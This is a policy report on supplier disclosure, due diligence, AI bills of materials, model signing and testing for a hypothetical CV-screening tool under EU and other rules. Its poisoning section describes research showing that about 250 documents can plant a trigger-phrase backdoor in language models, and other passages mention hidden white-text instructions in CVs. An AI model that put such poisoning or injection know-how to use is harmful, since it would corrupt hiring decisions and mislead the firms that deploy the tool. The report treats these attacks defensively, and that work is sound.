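Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the maker of a CV-screening tool has to manage risks, control data quality, achieve suitable accuracy and keep logs. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what suppliers could tell such a company to help it meet each duty. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the paper in a series that had support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these members are not responsible for the paper's contents. The lists are much longer than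 the EU form, although large technology companies might be expected to favour short ones.

The lists are first proposals for discussion, and Schnurr writes that suppliers "may" provide the items on them. A supplier's obligations to its customer also depend on Article 25 of the Act, which covers written agreements between the two.

| Duty | Items on Schnurr's list | What the EU form gives the firm |
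|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Intended purpose; risks to health, safety or fundamental rights; measures against them; scope of testing | Intended purpose and restrictions on use |
| Data | Content; quality checks; bias correction; composition; known gaps; results of bias checks | Types, broad origin, cleaning and processing |
| Accuracy | Average performance; how it varies between inputs, over time and between settings; how the supplier measured it | Nothing |
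| Robustness and security | Likely errors; triggers for worse performance; vulnerabilities; safeguards; patches | Nothing |
| Logs | Whether the supplier keeps logs of the system's operation; access to relevant ones | Nothing |

The "nothing" entries refer to the form's standard fields. A developer can add information, and the firm can request it.

Suppose the firm is worried about nurses who qualified abroad. Two fields on the form would help it decide what to test, but only authorities receive them. One lists the places and languages that the training data covers, and the other describes the measures the developer took against bias. If the firm knew that nearly all the text about nursing came from one country, it would have a good reason to first test how the model treats foreign diplomas. A regulator could learn this from the form, but it has little reason to ask until somebody complains.

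If the developer never tested the model on nursing diplomas, saying so would still be useful, because it would stop the firm from assuming that somebody else had done that testing. Schnurr's list has a place for this, under the scope of testing, but the form doesn't.

To defend against attacks that use hidden white text, the firm needs to know how often they work and which defences the developer recommends. Schnurr notes that information about vulnerabilities is particularly sensitive, but the firm could manage without the exact wording of the attacks.

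If a new model version returned "8 out of 10" instead of "8", the form's entry for output would stay the same, because both answers are text.

Lack of access to logs may be the easiest gap to overlook. Schnurr points out that a company using a model over the internet typically can't see the records kept by the cloud host or the model developer. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, the firm has to find out what the system did when it assessed the application. The firm's own records contain the CV and the score, but the host or developer may have recorded which version of the model answered and whether a safety filter interfered.

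Schnurr accepts that the firm can test the finished tool's performance itself, but argues that information from suppliers makes testing easier and helps the firm trace problems to their causes and find weaknesses that tests of the whole system might miss. This seems right, because a firm that finds low scores for foreign nurses still has to work out whether to rewrite its instructions or change its model.

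### How complete the documents are

In the largest of these studies of model cards, Liang and colleagues examined the models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. They then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 cards of the most downloaded models |
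|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they made a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Those who reported test results tended to give one figure for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues originally wanted results reported separately for different groups. However, these findings come from an old study that includes many small models no company would build a product on.

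Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face model cards in 2025 and graded whether each card covered a topic and in how much depth. Over 90% covered architecture and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, but often in a sentence or two without details. The cards also used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, which makes them hard to compare automatically. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, is one attempt to avoid this.

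For large commercial models, the best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. 34 of these cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then reply, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

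The final average was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data (its size, languages and subjects), earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing, and 32% for risks.

Several findings bear directly on the CV tool:

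- Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is.
- Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.
- Three published evidence that their safeguards work.
- All 13 kept a public log of changes, but six had no published rules for naming and retiring versions.

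Companies scored highest, at 75%, on safeguards for use further downstream, which include recommended defences against attacks. The maker of the CV tool may therefore find advice on hidden text more easily than evidence that the advice works.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the researchers changed how they measured. They replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added companies that disclose little, and received reports from seven companies instead of 14. The added companies don't explain the whole fall, because Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, although Mistral had stopped submitting a report. The clearest sign of a real decline is that some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions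 in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores also depend heavily on what researchers choose to count. Mamirov and colleagues wrote a checklist and had three language models grade public documents against it, and xAI scored about 80%. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of that checklist's weight, while about a third of the Stanford indicators concern data, computing and other inputs. The two projects may also have graded different versions of xAI's model.

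Neither project measured what companies tell customers in private, so a low score is weak evidence about what the maker of a CV tool could learn under a confidentiality agreement. However, a small firm may have trouble getting such an agreement.

Developers seem to disclose more when their customers are businesses. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies building on a model take on its risks and so want more information. This fits the economists' argument that sellers disclose when buyers care and can understand what they are told. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle, and the researchers think such companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top.

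It is too early to say what the EU rules have changed. Companies that signed the code of practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11 points more on average than those that did not. However, the code appeared halfway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues think it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. (Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the index, was also one of the code's authors.)

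### The box-ticking objection

A developer can fill in every field of a documentation form without telling its customers anything useful. Liang and colleagues found signs of this on Hugging Face. About 85% of the environmental sections matched text that model-building software had inserted automatically. Among the most downloaded models, 89% of the completed limitations sections contained disclaimers. A warning that the model is not for production use, for example, protects the developer but doesn't help customers find the model's faults.

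Earlier editions of the Stanford index also accepted vague answers. They gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even "text generation". The EU form allows vague answers too, since a developer can respond to the question about intended uses with "productivity enhancement", one of the form's own examples.

One response is to ask more precise questions. To earn the capabilities point in 2025, a company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training, and seven of the 13 did. Precise questions can also bring out new information. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time in response to the index's question. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the US government such protection had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The comparison is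 rough because the two groups of companies differ.

Automatically generated text can also be informative. Liang and colleagues welcomed the environmental sections because the software that wrote them had also tracked the emissions. A number a program records during training may well be more reliable than a paragraph an engineer writes from memory.

There is also some evidence that people read these documents. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared them with 92 similar models that they left alone. For both groups they measured weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after, relative to each model's earlier level. The estimated effect is

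(change in the 42 models) − (change in the 92 models),

which removes any rise or fall that affected both groups. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately in comparison. That suggests good documentation attracts users, and so gives developers a reason to write it. It does not show that those users chose better models or avoided any failures, and a card full of flattering half-truths might have done just as well.

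Developers find it hardest to treat disclosure as box-ticking when readers can check their answers. If a developer publishes the code and prompts behind a test, its customers can repeat the test, and the maker of the CV tool could often adapt it to nursing applications. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts for tests of their models' abilities, and only IBM did so for tests of risks.

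## Checking suppliers and components before relying on them

Model developers choose what to publish about their models, so due diligence requires a software firm to do some checking of its own. The firm also needs to check the components around the model. A CV-screening tool, for example, contains a program that extracts text from PDF files, a package that sends the text to the cloud host, and probably dozens of smaller pieces of free software written by strangers.

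### The procedure, step by step

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance*, the guidance addresses multinational companies that develop AI, use it or supply inputs for it. It covers far more than components, starting with company policy and ending with putting harm right. The parts about suppliers amount to six tasks for the maker of the CV tool.

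1. **List the components.** The OECD suggests that companies keep an up-to-date register of the AI systems they are linked to. The firm needs to go one level deeper and list what is inside each system.
2. **Establish where each one came from.** The firm needs to know who made a component, who has changed it since, and where its own copy came from. A model on a download site may be a retrained version of a retrained version.
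3. **Grade the risk.** The OECD combines likelihood with severity, and judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The model affects who gets a job, and the PDF reader opens files from strangers, so both rank high. The code that draws the tool's charts ranks low.
4. **Check, starting with the highest risks.** The OECD's suggested questions for a supplier include which standards it follows, which serious risks it has found, what it has done about them and how it tracks the results. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm can turn to academic studies or safety ratings while it keeps asking.
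5. **Record the result**, including the questions that got no answer.
6. **Repeat**, on a schedule and whenever something important changes, such as the model, the supplier or the law.

The OECD assesses risk by harm to people rather than by losses to the company. A firm that graded components by its own expected losses might spend its whole budget on the PDF reader and have nothing left for nursing diplomas.

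A company's responsibility also depends on how closely it is involved in a harm. The OECD gives the example of a company that trains a skin-cancer detector on images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling them. The company is only "directly linked" to that harm, but if it keeps buying the images and does nothing, it may come to contribute to it. To discourage companies from avoiding responsibility by not asking, the guidance expects every company to look for such harms and states that none should shift its responsibility to others.

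Thousands of firms can't each investigate every supplier, so the OECD recommends concentrating on "control points", the few companies that deal with very many others, such as chip makers and developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models). If a control point does its own due diligence properly, its customers can skip some of theirs. The lopsided network that Cen and colleagues mapped suggests that this could prevent much duplicated work.

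But a small customer has the least influence over these companies. The usual last resort in due diligence is to stop buying, and the OECD admits that some developers of general-purpose models may be difficult or impossible to leave. It recommends that a company in this position report the problem internally, keep watching the supplier and reconsider from time to time. This puts little pressure on a model developer. Regulators, or many customers acting together within competition law, would have a better chance of getting answers.

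In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, which represents civil society organisations, finds the guidance useful but is disappointed that the OECD did not identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

### A binding version in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has made part of this procedure law. Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that those components do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. The duty expressly covers free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

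The Cyber Resilience Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start at different times. The chapter on assessing whether products comply applies from 11 June 2026, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from the Italian software company noze. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the remaining duties, including due diligence over components, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million, according to the legal information service DataGuidance.

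The Act's preamble suggests several checks, depending on the risk, though the Act doesn't prescribe one set. A firm can check whether the component carries the EU's CE mark, whether it gets regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it needs further tests. The first three are quick to do for a PDF reader but much less informative for a language model, since nobody keeps a complete database of the phrases that make a model misbehave.

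It makes sense to put the duty on the manufacturer. A volunteer who gives away a PDF reader has no contract with the companies that use it and earns nothing from them, so a duty on the volunteer would mostly discourage volunteering. But a thousand manufacturers may each check the same package, or each hope that another will. The Act partly addresses this through duties that Huehn lists as separate requirements in *CRA for Manufacturers*: a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it, fix it and pass the fix upstream, so that other companies benefit from its check.

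It is less clear how far the Act reaches into AI supply chains. Article 3(6) defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, so a model file inside a product would probably count. A CV tool that employers use entirely through a website may not be a "product" under the Act. Where the duty does apply, it concerns only cybersecurity, so it does not require checking whether a model is unfair to foreign-trained nurses.

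### An AI bill of materials

Due diligence begins with an inventory of components, and software companies already have a machine-readable format for one, called a software bill of materials. When someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a component, a company with a good inventory can search it to find which of its products are affected within minutes. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

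In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for such a list, which the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries agreed in collaboration with the European Commission. The 50 elements fall into seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. They add to the elements for ordinary software, which the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated in July in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Neither the G7 elements nor the format is compulsory.

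Here is a shortened, hypothetical entry for the CV tool. A real one would be a structured file that other programs can read.

| G7 element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name, version, producer | CV Ranker 4.2, the software firm |
| System components | Rented language model; PDF reader 2.8; package that calls the cloud host 1.6; ranking code 4.2 |
| System data flow | Employer's website → tool → cloud host → model → tool → recruiter |
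| Intended application area | Recruitment |
| Model name, version, producer | General Model 5, version of 3 March 2026, the model developer |
| Model's known limitations | None stated for foreign qualifications |
| Model hash value | Unknown |
| Dataset provenance | Test data: 400 CVs of office workers, bought from an agency |
| Security controls | Filter for hidden text in CVs |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to the model developer's security notices |
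| Author, date, signature | The software firm, 1 October 2026, signed |

Entries that look like failures may be the most useful. A hospital that reads "400 CVs of office workers" learns that nobody has tried the tool on nurses. Writing "unknown" is also correct, because the working group asks authors to do so when they have no access to the model file, as with any model that runs on someone else's computers.

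All this depends on the firm being candid and keeping the list up to date. If the cloud host moves the firm to a newer model in November, the October list will be wrong, and readers won't be able to tell from the list itself.

The minimum elements also cover security more fully than how well a system works. The performance indicators cover resistance to manipulation and measures such as uptime, delays and the number of requests a system can handle. No element covers how accurately the system does its job or whether it treats groups of people differently, although some of this could go under known limitations. The working group considered but left out an element for how far a system makes decisions by itself. An employer would probably want to know whether a hiring tool rejects applicants automatically or only sorts them.

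The working group accepts that a list of components is not sufficient alone, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. Otherwise, a listed component may become dangerous without anyone noticing.

### Signing model files

A firm that downloads a model also needs to know that its copy is the one the developer released. It can check by comparing the file's hash, a short number computed from the whole file, with the hash of the developer's original. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit among billions of parameters gives a completely different hash. As long as the method is sound, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same hash, which is more than any computer could make.

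A hash has an obvious weakness. If the developer publishes it next to the model, an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature deals with this. The developer holds a secret key *s* and publishes a matching public key *p*. For a file *F* with hash *H*(*F*), the developer computes

σ = Sign(*s*, *H*(*F*))

and releases σ with the file. The customer computes the hash of its own copy, *F*′, and runs

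Verify(*p*, *H*(*F*′), σ),

which succeeds only if the copy is identical and the holder of *s* made the signature. The customer still has to get the right public key from somewhere it trusts.

The G7 elements include the model's hash and a signature on the bill of materials, but no separate signature on the model. A signed bill of materials that contains the hash serves nearly the same purpose, but the signature comes from whoever wrote the bill, who may not be the model's developer.

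A valid signature proves where a model file came from but doesn't show that the model is good. The maker of the CV tool can't even check a signature, because it rents its model and never has the file. It has to rely on the cloud host to tell it which model produced an output.

### Poisoned data and a stolen identity

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government intelligence and security agency, warns that ready-made models and other people's datasets may already be compromised when a developer obtains them. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker slips documents into a developer's training text so that the model learns a hidden behaviour.

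In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker can poison a large model without controlling a fixed percentage of its training data. Many people had assumed that attackers would need to, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

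Checking a sample of the data would be nearly hopeless. If a training set has *N* documents, 250 of them poisoned, a random sample of *n* misses every one with probability

(1 − 250/*N*)ⁿ.

An inspector who read 10,000 of 250 million documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and might not recognise it. To have a 50% chance of seeing one, the inspector would have to read nearly 700,000.

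The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to notice, and the largest model was small by the standards of today's commercial ones. Nobody knows whether the same number of documents would suffice for a subtler behaviour, such as raising the scores of certain applicants. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set and past the developer's filters. Still, the result weakens any assurance from a supplier that its dataset is too big to poison.

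Attackers can also attack the ordinary software around a model. In March 2026 they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source package for calling many companies' models through one interface. The versions stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. The Python Package Index, which distributes such software, blocked them within hours. Attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used, a few days earlier, and LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attackers got the project's publishing credentials that way.

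A thorough list of components has to include the tool that scans for dangerous ones, because in this case that tool was the dangerous component. Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped much, because the attackers were using it. Companies whose systems were set to accept only an older version with a known hash would not have downloaded the new versions.

The table sets bills of materials and signing against the main ways the CV tool's components could fail.

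| Problem | Bill of materials | Hash or signature |
|---|---|---|
| PDF reader has a published vulnerability | Catches it, if the firm compares the list with vulnerability databases | Misses it, because the file is genuine |
| Someone alters a model on a download site | Catches it only through the hash it contains | Catches it |
| Attackers publish malware under the maker's identity | Shows who is affected once somebody raises the alarm | Misses it, unless the firm insists on an older file |
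| Training data contains poisoned documents | Helps only if it records the sources and somebody identifies the bad one | Misses it |
| Cloud host replaces a rented model | Misses it until someone updates the list | Has no file to check |
| Model misreads foreign nursing diplomas | May show that nobody tested for it | Misses it |

Only testing has much chance of catching the last problem, and even good tests may not hit on an attacker's trigger phrase.

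### Who must do what under the UK code and the European standard

In January 2025 the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* set out 13 voluntary principles, which the government hoped would become an international standard. In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which builds on the code and keeps most of its wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's requirements.

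Both documents name the actor for nearly every provision, which is rare in this field. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, so the term covers the company that trained the model and the firm that built the CV tool. "System Operators" embed or deploy AI in their own infrastructure, or do so for others under contract. The employer is probably a System Operator, and the software firm may be one too if it runs the tool for its customers. "Data Custodians" control the data and the permissions to use it. In the table, "required" means that the text uses "shall", which does not by itself create a legal duty.

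| Provision | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the security risks of an external component and carry out due diligence on it | Developers, System Operators | Required |
| Carry out due diligence on an external provider | Developers, System Operators | Required |
| Ensure that the provider follows the code or standard | Developers, System Operators | Recommended |
| Keep an inventory of assets and their connections | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Required |
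| Follow secure supply-chain processes for software | Developers, System Operators | Required |
| Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured component | System Operators | Required |
| Assess the risks of such a component and add safeguards | Developers, System Operators | Required |
| Share that written justification with end-users | System Operators | Required |
| Repeat evaluations of a released model before using it | Developers, System Operators | Required |
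| Tell end-users before updating a model | System Operators | Required |
| Publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Developers | Required |
| Record where public training data came from and how they obtained it | Developers | Required |
| Give the system's documentation to operators downstream | Developers | Recommended |

The customer must check the product, but the supplier is only advised to provide the documents needed for that check. An employer that follows the code and gets no answers must justify in writing its decision to use the product anyway. Both texts give the lack of another supplier as an example of an acceptable reason. In a market with few model developers, employers may often use that reason.

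The provision on training data is a sensible response to poisoning. ETSI recognises that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it recommends that developers record at least the source of public data and the date they obtained it. These records don't prevent poisoning, but they make it easy to check whether a model was trained on a website later found to be poisoned, which would otherwise be impossible.

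The UK government says that companies that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are probably outside the code, though other codes may cover them. That leaves a gap for a pure reseller, which may be the only company the customer deals with.

### When the supplier is the risk: Chinese open-weight models

Lists and signatures help a customer confirm that a component came from a certain company, but the customer still has to decide whether to trust that company. In 2026, this question became political in the United States.

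On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House of Representatives committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, according to the cybersecurity news outlet The Record (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

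The report acknowledges that the companies chose the Chinese models for ordinary reasons. The models are cheap and easy to customise, and they work well. There is also a security argument for using them. A firm that downloads a model can run it on its own machines without sending any CVs to China, keep the same version for years, and check its hash. The Chinese developer can't switch it off or change it. In these respects the firm has more control than it would over an American model it rents.

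The firm can't rule out a hidden behaviour by reading a model's billions of parameters. The poisoning experiment supports the chairmen's worry, because a model can behave normally until the trigger appears. But it also shows why nationality is only a rough guide to risk. An outsider who got a few hundred documents onto the web might poison an American model as easily as a Chinese one. The developer has far more opportunity than an outsider, though, and a government may be able to put pressure on the developer.

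A ban is therefore easier to defend for military networks than for a tool that suggests restaurant names. A company can obey either ban only if it knows which models its products contain, and many may not know if a supplier further up the chain chose them. The chairmen's estimate that removal would take years is an argument for bills of materials.

### When the supplier is the risk: the Pentagon and Anthropic

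The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has a dispute with the American model developer Anthropic over the department's concern that Anthropic would keep too much control after the sale.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news article that quotes the court's opinion at length, recounts the events that led to the case. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180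 days.

The department gave three main reasons. Anthropic would not allow all lawful uses, and it could alter the model's safeguards and weights. One of its executives had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, which made officials doubt whether the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

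On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without having bad motives, because the law covers the possibility that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Even with no kill switch, Anthropic uses training to shape what each new version of Claude will do, and the department cannot keep using an old version forever.

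Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the practical case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that an armed force faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. An army has a real problem if it learns during an operation that its software won't do something, whatever the supplier's reasons.

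The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read "manipulate" more narrowly. The law uses it alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took it to require subversion and deception, not the open enforcement of terms the customer knew about. She also pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would have to either accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading seems better suited to supply chains generally. Nearly every developer of a rented model retrains it and publishes an acceptable-use policy, so if those two facts make a supplier a security risk, the label hardly distinguishes one supplier from another. The majority's best reply is that the department did not rely on those facts alone, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess how much uncertainty an army can tolerate. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according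 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The court also accepted that the Secretary could exclude Claude entirely instead of examining every use of it by every major contractor. The OECD's procedure instead starts with case-by-case checks and keeps exclusion as a last resort. Exclusion is quicker, and a customer with the Pentagon's buying power can realistically threaten it. However, exclusion treats a contractor's harmless office use the same as use in combat.

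On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set aside a separate designation made under another law. It described the government's actions in February and March as including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and called the record behind those actions "slim". The Washington court said it did not dispute this conclusion under the narrower law, but did not consider itself bound by it.

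On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November 2026.

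## What each company can test, and what its results prove

A component from a trusted supplier can still fail in a particular product. The firm that makes the CV-screening tool could list, sign and trace every component and still not know whether the tool marks down nurses who qualified abroad. To find out, someone has to run nurses' CVs through the tool and compare the scores.

### Four companies, four kinds of test

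| Company | What it can test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's abilities, refusals and resistance to attack | How the model behaves inside the tool |
| Cloud host | Whether its copy answers like the developer's, and copes with heavy use | Whether those answers are any good for recruitment |
| Software firm | The whole tool, on sample CVs | Applicants unlike the samples, and later versions of the model |
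| Employer | The tool on its own applicants, and what recruiters do with the scores | Why a score is wrong |

A model that passes a test at one level may not pass at the next, because each company changes what the model receives or what happens to its answer. A model developer can test resistance to hidden instructions by sending them straight to the model. In the CV tool, the instructions arrive inside a PDF, after the firm's system prompt and perhaps another from the host. The tool is safer than the model alone if the PDF reader drops white text, but it may be less safe if the firm's prompt tells the model to take the applicant's wishes into account. The firm can't tell from the developer's figure whether its tool is more or less safe than the model.

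The employer has the most realistic test, but it sees far fewer applicants than the software firm and learns how people perform only if it hires them. A hospital could confirm for years that high scorers do well without discovering that the tool also rejects good nurses, who go to work elsewhere. To find these mistakes, recruiters would have to read a random sample of the rejected CVs, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

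### Who has to test under the AI Act

The provider, normally the software firm, must test a high-risk system such as the CV tool. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires testing before the system goes on the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The firm might decide, for example, that the tool may put no more than 2% of well-qualified nurses in the bottom half of the list, wherever they trained. Writing this down before testing stops the firm from looking at the results and then deciding that they are good enough. However, the firm chooses the threshold itself, provided it is appropriate to the tool's purpose.

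Article 9 also requires the firm to manage risks throughout the system's life, with regular review. It sets no interval for repeating the tests.

*Article 15*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers roughly what this report calls functioning, resilience and security. A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The article gives no numbers but requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers did not think the existing ones were sufficient. The duty applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

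The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider specifies this purpose, so a firm that says its tool suits office jobs has much less to test than one that says it suits any job.

Under *Article 55*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the model developer has a testing duty if its model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 it has had to evaluate such models with state-of-the-art methods, and to attack them deliberately and document the results. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that the developer must also assess and reduce Union-level risks, which can spread widely along the value chain and include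 risks to fundamental rights. A model that misread foreign diplomas in hundreds of hiring tools might pose such a risk, but the developer would have to think of testing how it reads diplomas.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. None of the three articles gives the host or the employer a duty to test, unless it counts as a provider itself. Nobody has an explicit duty to check that the host's copy of a model behaves like the one its developer tested. The software firm will notice a large difference if it tests through the host that its customers use, but that test won't detect changes the host makes afterwards.

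### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the firm runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
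|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

So a system could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent. If the firm makes 3,000 CVs by writing 30 versions of each of 100 originals, and the tool treats all versions of an original alike, the firm has effectively run 100 tests and the bound is 3%. The test CVs must also resemble the ones the tool will receive. If only 30 of the 3,000 belong to nurses who trained abroad, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the tool fails on fewer than about one in ten such CVs.

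The formula is much less useful for security, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If one hidden phrase in 10,000 fools the tool, a random test of 3,000 phrases will probably miss it. But an applicant who finds the phrase can use it every time and post it online.

Comparing two versions of a tool takes more tests than people tend to expect. Let *p*₁ be the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the firm needs roughly

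*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

tests of each version. For a rise from 1% to 2%, that is about 2,300 per version. A rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280, but a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700. A hospital with 400 applicants a year has no hope of noticing that its tool has become twice as bad, whereas a software firm with 100 such customers could.

The firm can save a lot of work by keeping its CVs and running the same ones through both versions. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old mistakes and adds some of its own, about 800 CVs are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. The saving will usually be smaller, because language models can give different answers to the same question each time.

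### Parts that pass in a product that fails

The CV tool has a PDF reader, a hosting service, a model and some ranking code. If each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the tool needs all of them, it works

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 96%

of the time. Four suppliers can each truthfully report one failure in a hundred, and the customer gets nearly four.

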